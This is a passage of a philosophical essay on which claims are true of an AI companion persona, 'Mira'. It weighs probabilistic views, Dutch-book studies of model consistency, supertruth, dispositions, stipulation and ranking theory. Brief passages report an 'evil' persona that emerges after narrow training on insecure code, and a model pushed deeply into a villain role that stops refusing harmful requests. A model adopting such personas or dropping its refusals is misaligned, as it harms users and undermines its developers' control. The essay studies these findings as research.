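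A standard challenge to Jeffrey is that he treats probabilities as subjective yet regards some probabilistic judgements as better than others. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that he can meet it. The challenge is easier to meet for personas, because we can judge a forecast by how closely it matches the frequency of each description in the model's output.

Rudner also objected that a scientist who says a hypothesis has probability p seems to have accepted a hypothesis after all, namely that its probability is p. Jeffrey counted this among the weightiest objections, and answered that scientists shouldn't accept the hypothesis about the probability either. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, his mature position was that probabilistic judgement is "basic and irreducible".

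A defender of the probability-only view of personas doesn't have to go that far, because "95% of this model's descriptions make Mira patient" is a claim about a computer program and can simply be true.

The other answer is that the probabilities are the model's own credences. We might say, for example, that the model is 95% confident that Mira is patient. This makes sense only if the model has degrees of confidence that are consistent with each other and guide what it does. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether models meet these conditions.

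### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports tests of nine models on 500 cases in each of three fields. The models judged whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked three questions about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision. They then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models it could, ranking cases correctly roughly 80–95% of the time.

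Twelve of the decisions tested whether models use the right threshold. In one wording, the model should act if the probability was above one third. In another, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, the model could take a bet to win two points or lose one. All three imply a threshold of one third, by the formula we used for the publisher. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the question mentioned a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, came closest to the thresholds it was given, whatever the wording.

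This is good evidence that capable models can use probabilities as Jeffrey recommended. But the researchers also had two models reason about a case in five different ways, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had just written. A model's credence therefore seems to be partly a property of the conversation so far, and not only of the network.

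### Dutch books against language models

Dutch books give a stricter test because they show whether a model's stated probabilities could all come from one distribution. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had 15 models forecast share prices. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events they could build from these, such as a return in either of the two middle ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, then computed the set of bets that would guarantee the largest profit against the model's answers.

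In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges for the return, but 0.8167 to the return falling in one or the other. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bet on each range separately and against the combination, with a third of the total stake on each bet, would make a profit of about 1.1% whatever happened.

A bettor could guarantee an average profit of about 0.2% of the amount staked against GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and about 20% against Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. The models' forecasts differed much less in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B also became significantly less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, but the inconsistency almost disappeared when it answered all 14 questions in a single reply.

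Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three basic rules of probability. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half the scenarios. When the questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of probabilities that persists from one conversation to the next.

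Consistent answers within a conversation don't show that the model had those probabilities before anyone asked. The model may fit each answer to the ones already in the text, as a chatbot does when it plays 20 questions without having picked an object.

We also have reason to expect inconsistency from a system that plays many characters. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a training text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Each writes in their own style 80% of the time and in the other's 20% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first author's style and 0.2 in the second's. Someone who bet against the claim in the first style and for it in the second would be certain to make a profit of 0.6. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model already predicts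 the text correctly.

Dragonevskiy tested this with small open models, asking the same questions in Russian and in English. The average guaranteed profit was 0.15 per unit staked for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. Training the smaller model against such bets made its answers more consistent, but half of the initial runs failed. In some of those, the model gave every claim a probability of about 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but uninformative.

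None of these studies asked models about their own personas, but they give us good reason to base the probability-only view on the observer's forecasts rather than the model's credences. A model may state different probabilities for the same claim about Mira in two conversations, and we wouldn't know which to use. The shares of her descriptions can't conflict in this way, because nobody can make a Dutch book against them as long as each description is consistent.

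### Why say that Mira is patient?

An obvious objection is that people don't talk like this. Jeffrey admitted that his account "bears no resemblance to our ordinary conception of science", since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without adding how probable they are. People also say simply that a companion is patient. Mira says where she grew up without giving odds, and a developer has to write something definite in her description.

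Jeffrey's example of a frozen lake suggests a reply. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would enjoy skating as much as they would hate getting wet. Going out is the better choice, although, as Jeffrey says, "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". The skater commits fully to an action without being certain that the ice will hold. In the same way, stating something flatly can be an all-or-nothing act even when the speaker is only partly confident of it. Jeffrey quotes de Finetti's similar point that deciding means choosing an action, not accepting a hypothesis.

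This explains a lot about how people describe personas. A reviewer may write "Mira is patient" because a short sentence is more useful than a percentage, and few readers will meet an impatient Mira. The reviewer wouldn't write that she isn't from town 1. That is just as probable, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. Writing all 20 denials would be worse, because they would certainly include a mistake. A developer who puts "Mira is patient" in a prompt is making her patient more often, not reporting a fact. Developers also have good reason to let Mira answer "Brest" when someone asks where she is from, because a companion who replied with a list of probabilities would be tiresome.

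The reply explains when it makes sense to say "Mira is patient", but not what that sentence means. Two users could agree on all the probabilities and on how bad each possible mistake would be, and still disagree about whether she is "really" patient. A defender of the reply has to say that they have nothing left to disagree about, except perhaps how to use the word "patient". That seems right for her home town, when the model spreads its answers evenly over 20 places. It is harder to accept for a trait that her developer deliberately gave her.

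### Can we reason without settled points?

Reasoning also seems to require us to take some things as settled. Someone planning a story about Mira will assume that she is from Brest and work out the rest from there. Silva notes that, on some views, belief and confidence are separate attitudes with different roles in our thinking. One role of belief might be to settle a question so that we can move on.

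Christensen can explain much of this with probabilities. Because "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" entail "Socrates is mortal", we should be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the two premises together. The story's author can also suppose that Mira is from Brest, without believing it, and ask how probable other claims are on that supposition.

Talbott objects that no human being could keep all their degrees of confidence consistent. Without looking it up, Christensen's ideal thinker would be certain that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is 2, whereas a sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Mira poses a similar problem, because her 45 traits can combine in about 35 trillion ways and nobody can keep a probability in mind for each.

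For personas, though, we can keep track of the probabilities with a computer file. If the file contains 1,000 descriptions of Mira, the author can pick out those in which she is in Brest and count how many of them also make her a keen sailor. Users without such a file will still treat some points as settled, much as people round numbers when they do sums in their heads. This may be sensible, but it doesn't show that there is any fact about Mira beyond the probabilities.

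### When Mira contradicts herself

The probability-only view is least convincing about things a persona has already said. Suppose Mira told a user last week that she has a brother, and the conversation is still in the text the model sees. The user will regard the brother as a fact about her. On this view, the only fact is that the text contains the sentence. Given that text, the probability that her next mention of the subject includes a brother is perhaps 0.99.

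This works as a forecast, and in some ways it is easier than forecasting people. Jeffrey describes a listener who knows that the voice on a recording belongs to one of two actors, Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. After a few words, the listener is 90% sure that it is Gielgud but can't say what in the sound convinced them. With Mira, the evidence is written down word for word, and the model's probabilities depend on exactly those words.

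But suppose she now says that she is an only child. The user will think she has made a mistake. The reply's low probability, about 1%, doesn't explain why, since a reply mentioning that she keeps bees might be just as improbable, and nobody would call that a mistake. The user objects because she had already told them about her brother and they expected her to stand by it. A defender could say that contradictory replies are undesirable as well as improbable, because users dislike them, but would still need to explain that expectation.

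## What could replace the threshold?

The user who objects when Mira forgets her brother is relying on what she told them earlier, not on how often the model gives her a brother. That suggests we could look for the truth about her in the conversation instead of the probabilities. The table lists this and five other replacements for the threshold. The last column shows what is true about Mira's home town under each replacement before anyone has asked her, when the model's descriptions are split evenly between 20 towns.

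| Replacement | A claim is true of Mira if | Her home town |
|---|---|---|
| Supertruth | it holds in every admissible description | One of the 20, but no particular one |
| Truth within a conversation | the conversation so far settles it | Nothing yet |
| Stable disposition | it belongs to the profile that best explains her behaviour | Nothing |
| Stipulation | the developer's or user's text lays it down | Nothing |
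| Whole description | it holds in one chosen description | One particular town |
| Ranking | every version of her in which it fails is far-fetched | One of the 20, but no particular one |

All six replacements can keep conjunction closure for the same reason. On the threshold account, different claims can fail in different descriptions. Each replacement first fixes either a set of descriptions, a text, or a profile, and then requires every claim to hold throughout it. If two claims each hold throughout it, so does their conjunction.

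### Truth in every admissible description

Supertruth comes from work on vague words. *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) explains that we can make a vague language precise in several ways, which philosophers call precisifications. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification and superfalse if it is false on every one. Otherwise it has no truth value. For a persona, the model's descriptions can serve as the precisifications.

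If we admit all of Mira's descriptions, it is supertrue that she is from one of the 20 towns, and no claim about a particular town is either supertrue or superfalse. This is the result we wanted. But random sampling produces exceptions to almost everything else, which is why the threshold account uses a threshold below 1. Suppose that in one description in 1,000, Mira can't read. A researcher who takes 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of seeing no such description and reporting that it is supertrue that she can read. The more samples the researcher takes, the fewer claims will count as supertrue.

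So we need a rule for discarding samples. Varzi warns that it is notoriously difficult to say which precisifications are admissible, and the same is true of descriptions. We can certainly discard descriptions that contradict what the developer wrote, but that doesn't rule out an impatient Mira if the developer didn't mention patience.

We could instead discard the least probable descriptions. We would rank them from most to least probable and keep the top ones until they make up at least 90% of the total, along with any that tie with the last one kept. This keeps all 20 towns, because they tie. If Mira's 45 traits are independent, the rule keeps every description that lacks at most four of them. No single trait is supertrue, because some of the remaining descriptions lack it, but "Mira has at least 41 of these traits" is. The rule also handles Mira's birthday, which was a problem for Leitgeb's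 stability theory. If 92% of the descriptions put her in Brest and 8% in Marseille, the Brest descriptions still come first when we divide both groups evenly by birth month, so it stays true that she is from Brest.

It fails when we divide the groups unevenly. Suppose the model always gives the Marseille Mira the same street but spreads the Brest Mira evenly over 20 streets. The Marseille description then has a probability of 0.08, and each Brest description has 0.046. The Marseille description is now the most probable, so asking for Mira's address leaves her home town unsettled.

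A third option is to discard samples in which something went wrong, however common they are. In an earlier example, the model wrote a different character with none of Mira's traits in 5% of samples. If we discard those samples, all 45 traits become supertrue, and so does their conjunction. But to call those samples mistakes, we need a prior idea of who Mira is supposed to be.

David Sanford, and later Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore, doubted that we can learn what a vague language means by studying precise ones. Similarly, we might doubt that we can learn about Mira, an incomplete character, by studying completed versions of her. Varzi replies that the objection loses its force if the vague language simply is a cluster of precise ones. A defender of supertruth could likewise say that Mira simply is the collection of her descriptions. That answers the objection, but it makes discarding any of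 the descriptions harder to justify.

### What the conversation settles

Instead, a claim could be true of Mira in a conversation once the text so far settles it. If she has told a user that she has a brother, she has one in that conversation, whatever she tells other users. If she later says she is an only child, she is wrong, which explains the user's objection better than a low probability does. Conjunction closure holds as long as the text is consistent, because any character who fits the text fits all the claims it settles.

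A conversation can settle a question gradually. In the earlier example where a user asked Mira about the 20 towns one at a time, she could deny 11 of them before the probability of the next denial fell below 0.9. If each denial counts as true once she has made it, then it is true in this conversation that she is from one of the other nine.

The order of the questions determines which nine towns are left. Mira is left with towns 12 to 20 if the user starts with town 1 and counts up, but with towns 1 to 9 if the user starts with town 20 and counts down. A user could produce any of the 167,960 possible sets of nine by choosing which towns to ask about.

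The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed the same procedure for belief. On his view, once we accept a claim, we may treat it as certain when we work out the probabilities of other claims. After we accept that enough lottery tickets will lose, the claim that the next one will lose is no longer probable enough to accept, so we never reach a contradiction. This lets us keep both conjunction closure and the principle that high probability is enough for acceptance. But Douven (2012) shows in *The Sequential Lottery Paradox* that combining that principle with Harman's leads to another paradox.

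The combination is dangerous because it can lead someone to believe something very improbable. When n tickets remain, the next one has a probability of 1 − 1/n of losing, so with a threshold of 0.9 the procedure always stops at nine tickets, however many there were at the start. Someone who considered the tickets in a 1,000-ticket lottery in order would come to believe that the winner was among the last nine, although the chance of this was only 0.9%. Someone with the same evidence who started from the other end would believe that it was among the first nine.

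This is absurd for a lottery, because the order in which people think about the tickets doesn't affect which one wins. But the order of questions does affect Mira's background, as audience suggestions affect an improvised story. When she denies being from town 1, the denial enters the text, and the model's later descriptions tend to be consistent with it. The procedure is therefore reasonable for Mira only if she actually makes the denials. If we ran through them silently before the conversation began, we would be choosing her home town by the order of a list.

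Truth of this kind belongs to the Mira of one conversation, and several philosophers think that is where we should look for a character. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks they are best understood as virtual entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than as models or hardware. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may keep the cart going, but the shopper deals with one persistent cart. By extension, "Where is Mira from?" may be incomplete unless we specify the conversation, just as we can't say what is in the Amazon shopping cart without specifying the shopper.

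Keeling and Street defend a similar position in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more efficiently than by listing every detail. On their view, characters are real patterns in a conversation, because we predict the conversation best by crediting them with beliefs and desires. A character that a model could play but hasn't yet is only potential. If so, Mira doesn't exist before her first conversation, so the 20 denials can't be true of her and the lottery case doesn't arise.

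But we would lose most general claims about Mira. A developer who runs 1,000 test conversations and reports that she is patient would be describing 1,000 characters with the same name. Even one conversation may contain more than one character. Keeling and Street think that a character can survive gradual change, as a child survives growing up, but that a prompt designed to break the model's rules may replace one character with another. We would then have to decide whether what the first character said about her brother is true of the second.

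*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a Claude model that had to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the next line, which ended with that word. If the service had switched to another model after the words "His hunger", the new model would have read the same text and might have ended the line with "habit". So a change of model preserves what Mira has said but may change what she was about to say. This is a reason to count only what the text settles, not everything it makes probable under the current model.

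### What explains her behaviour

People who call Mira patient usually mean that she is disposed to be patient, not just that she has been patient so far in one conversation. We could therefore say that a claim is true of her if it belongs to the profile that best explains how she behaves.

This extends interpretationism, a theory of mind that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to language models. Beckmann and Butlin explain that, under this theory, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein compares this to geology, where tectonic plates exist if and only if they are part of the best theory. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), what counts under both interpretationism and one form of dispositionalism, a neighbouring theory, is how an agent is disposed to act. Goldstein and Lederman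 treat each conversation as a separate agent, so applying their idea to Mira across all her conversations goes beyond their proposal.

The best profile has to be simple as well as accurate, and this helps with the lottery paradox. We can measure how useful a claim is by how much it shortens a record of Mira's descriptions. Recording whether she is patient takes one bit per description, a bit being the answer to one yes/no question. If we know that she is patient 95% of the time, an efficient code needs only about 0.29 bits on average. Recording which of the 20 towns she is from takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. We could try to save space by first recording whether she is from town 1, which is rarely the case, and then recording which of the other 19 towns she is from when she isn't. The average length is

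$$0.286 + 0.95 \times \log_2 19 \approx 4.32$$

which is no shorter. "Mira is patient" and "Mira is not from town 1" have the same probability, but only the first makes the record shorter. It therefore has a place in the profile, and the denial doesn't.

The same test works when the traits themselves form a lottery. In an earlier example, every description gave Mira exactly one flaw from a list of 20. The most useful summary is that she has exactly one of these flaws. Adding that she is probably patient does not improve that summary.

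Dispositions also offer a good answer to the preface paradox. A patient person can lose their temper occasionally, because being patient means something like staying calm on nearly all occasions. Mira can therefore have all 45 traits even if she fails to show one or two of them in a typical conversation. There is still a cut-off for how often a patient person may snap, but it is part of the meaning of "patient". Conjunction closure still holds, because Mira is patient and generous if she meets the standard for each word. Similarly, Mira tends not to name any particular town, and all 20 of these tendencies are compatible with her always naming one of them.

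This answer doesn't settle Mira's home town, because coming from Brest isn't a tendency. It also works only when the samples record how she behaves. If 5% of the model's biographies call her a lifelong bully, those biographies can't be describing a kind woman on a bad day.

Beckmann and Butlin offer some evidence that models contain profiles of the right sort. They define personas as stable profiles of dispositions that we can recognise when they recur. They hypothesise that a network's activity tends to settle in certain regions, from which it is hard to dislodge, and that these regions correspond to personas. They find partial evidence for at least three personas: the helpful assistant, an "evil" persona that can appear after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, and "Aura", which claims to be conscious.

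In a small experiment, researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had become the persona Aura. They then moved the stored activity from its earlier turns about 15% along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model". A persona's profile can therefore depend on internal activity as well as on what the text says about it, at least in this model.

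If the regions are real, they could supply the rule that supertruth lacked. We could admit only the samples in which the network stays in Mira's region and discard the rest as someone else's. But if the regions shade into one another, we would have to choose where Mira's region ends, and that choice would be another threshold.

Mira may not even have a region of her own. Beckmann and Butlin think many characters are shallow roles that a deeper persona plays. For example, a model can imitate Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. An assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, although a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the role does not. A companion whose developer wrote a few lines about her is probably a role the assistant plays. Among the roles that Lu and colleagues studied, only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted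 for 70% of the variation. A region in a space with so few dimensions might determine whether Mira is helpful, but probably not whether she likes dogs.

### What the developer or user wrote

Developers settle some questions about a persona by writing down the answers. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes a character and a set of values. On the stipulation account, a claim is true of Mira if such a text states or implies it. She would be a nurse if her developer wrote that she is, even if one sample out of 50 describes her as a baker.

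Conjunction closure holds if the text is consistent, but the account leaves nearly everything unsettled. It doesn't even settle that Mira is from one of the 20 towns, because the model produced that list. It also leaves open who may stipulate. A user who writes "you grew up in Brest" could reasonably expect this to hold for the rest of the conversation. If the developer had already written "Marseille", we would need a rule about whose text takes precedence.

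A very short text also leaves unclear what its writer has stipulated. Keeling and Street's example is the prompt "You are a pirate". They suspect that the resulting character is too thin for talk of its beliefs and desires to explain much, because we can predict its pirate clichés from the prompt and the model's tendency to continue text. Whether this pirate owns a parrot depends on how much of the stereotype we think the four-word prompt implies.

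If the developer wrote that Mira is patient, but she snaps at users in 40% of conversations, we would naturally conclude that the developer tried to make her patient and failed. It would be odd to insist that she is patient because the text says so. But if the developer wrote that she is from Brest, and she sometimes says she is from Marseille, we would conclude that she or the model had made a mistake.

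This suggests using stipulation for Mira's biography and dispositions for her temperament. Conjunctions cause no difficulty, since "Mira is from Brest and is patient" is true if the text makes the first part true and her behaviour makes the second part true. Contradictions could still arise if the biography included claims about her temperament, such as that she has never lost her temper. We would then need to decide whether to rely on the text or her behaviour.

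### Choosing one description

A developer who wants more truths about Mira than the text provides can choose a single description of her and count everything in it as true. As long as the description is consistent, the truths about her are too, and conjunction closure holds. But this settles every question the description answers, including those the threshold account was meant to leave open.

A rule that picks the most probable description can't choose among the 20 towns, because they are equally probable. Any rule that uses only logic and probability has to treat them alike. Douven and Williamson built their general argument about lotteries on this kind of symmetry. To choose a town, we need something else, such as alphabetical order or a random draw. If we draw town 7, it becomes true that Mira is from there, although she is from another town in 95% of the descriptions.

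Such an arbitrary choice is harmless if the developer adds town 7 to Mira's prompt, or stores it where the model can't change it, as in the protocols for guessing games. The developer is then stipulating Mira's home town, which is sensible because real people's home towns are arbitrary too. Otherwise, the choice doesn't affect what Mira says, and there is a 95% chance that she will name a different town to the next user.

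The most probable description can also be unrepresentative. If Mira's 45 traits are independent, the most probable description gives her all 45 and has a probability of about 0.1. A typical description leaves out two. Choosing the description that disagrees least with the others, on average, also gives her all 45. Either way, we would describe a more virtuous Mira than users normally meet.

### Ranking functions

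The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in 1983 as an alternative to probabilities. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, describe the theory and test whether people reason in accordance with it. A ranking function κ gives each claim a whole number, starting at 0, that measures how strongly we disbelieve it. A rank of 0 means that we don't disbelieve the claim at all, and an infinite rank means that we consider it impossible. We believe a claim if we disbelieve its negation to some degree. A claim and its negation can't both have a rank above 0, though both can have a rank of 0, which leaves the question open. The rule for "or" is

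$$\kappa(A \text{ or } B) = \min\{\kappa(A), \kappa(B)\}$$

For Mira, a claim's rank can measure how far-fetched a version of her would have to be for the claim to hold. A claim is true of her if its negation has a rank above 0. Suppose "Mira is impatient" has rank 1 and "Mira is mean" has rank 2. Then "Mira is patient" and "Mira is generous" are both true. Their conjunction is also true, because its negation, "Mira is impatient or mean", has rank 1, the smaller of the two ranks. The smaller of two positive numbers is always positive, so conjunction closure holds in general.

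The rule for "or" also applies to the 20 towns. Mira is certainly from one of them, so that claim has rank 0, and by the rule at least one of the towns must have rank 0. Since nothing distinguishes the towns, they all have rank 0, and none of the 20 denials is true.

Go and Anderson describe the solution differently, saying that ranking theory gives every lottery ticket a high rank of disbelief while we still believe that one ticket must win. The rule for "or" doesn't allow this. If every ticket had rank 5, "one of the tickets will win" would have rank 5 too, so we would have to disbelieve it. Ranking theory avoids the paradox only if we don't disbelieve, of any particular ticket, that it will win. Many people would find that hard to accept about a real lottery, but it is what we want to say about Mira.

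The theory does less well with preface cases, because ranks don't add up the way small probabilities do. If each of Mira's possible faults has rank 1, then "she has at least one of these faults" also has rank 1, whether there are 45 of them or 1,000. So on this theory it is true that she has no faults, even if she has at least one in nearly every description.

Ranks are useful when a conversation contradicts itself, as when Mira mentions a brother and later says she is an only child. A version of her who misspoke once is less far-fetched than one who has been lying throughout, so we can assume she misspoke and go on reasoning about her.

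We still have to get the ranks from somewhere. Go and Anderson consider a formula that compares each option's probability with that of the most probable option:

$$\kappa(A) = \log_b P(A) - \log_b P_{\max}$$

where b is a number between 0 and 1. This gives all 20 of Mira's towns rank 0, as it should. But Odile is from Brest in 30% of her descriptions and from Marseille in 25%. With b at 0.001, the value that fitted Go and Anderson's first experiment best, Marseille gets a rank of about 0.03. That is above 0, and so are the ranks of the less probable towns, so it would be true that Odile is from Brest.

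Rounding to the nearest whole number avoids this result but brings back a threshold. An option gets a rank above 0 only if it is less than about one thirty-second as probable as the favourite. Impatience is one nineteenth as probable as patience, so by that standard it is unsettled whether Mira is patient. A developer could assign ranks by hand instead, but would then be stipulating what counts as far-fetched.

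People don't naturally follow the rule for "or" either. In Go and Anderson's first experiment, 168 students rated how surprised they would be to meet someone from Quebec who spoke only a certain language. The median rank was 5 for Spanish, 10 for Urdu and 8 for "Spanish or Urdu". Ranking "Spanish or Urdu" above Spanish is a mistake by any standard, because anyone who speaks only Spanish fits both descriptions. Across all the experiment's scenarios, only 39% of the ratings for "or" claims matched the lower of the two ranks, as the rule requires. Go and Anderson conclude that people roughly average the ranks. Averaging would preserve conjunction closure, since the average of two positive numbers is positive, but it would make some claims more far-fetched than claims that entail them.

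Participants did better with negation, and in every task but one they avoided disbelieving both a claim and its negation. The exception was a lottery in which they imagined holding 900 of the 1,000 tickets. Many disbelieved both that they would win and that they would lose, which Go and Anderson attribute to scepticism about gambling. Spohn's theory is about how people ought to believe, so these results don't refute it, but they affect how anyone could use it for personas. A developer who wanted users to rank claims about Mira could ask them about single traits and towns, but should use the rule to calculate the ranks of "or" claims.
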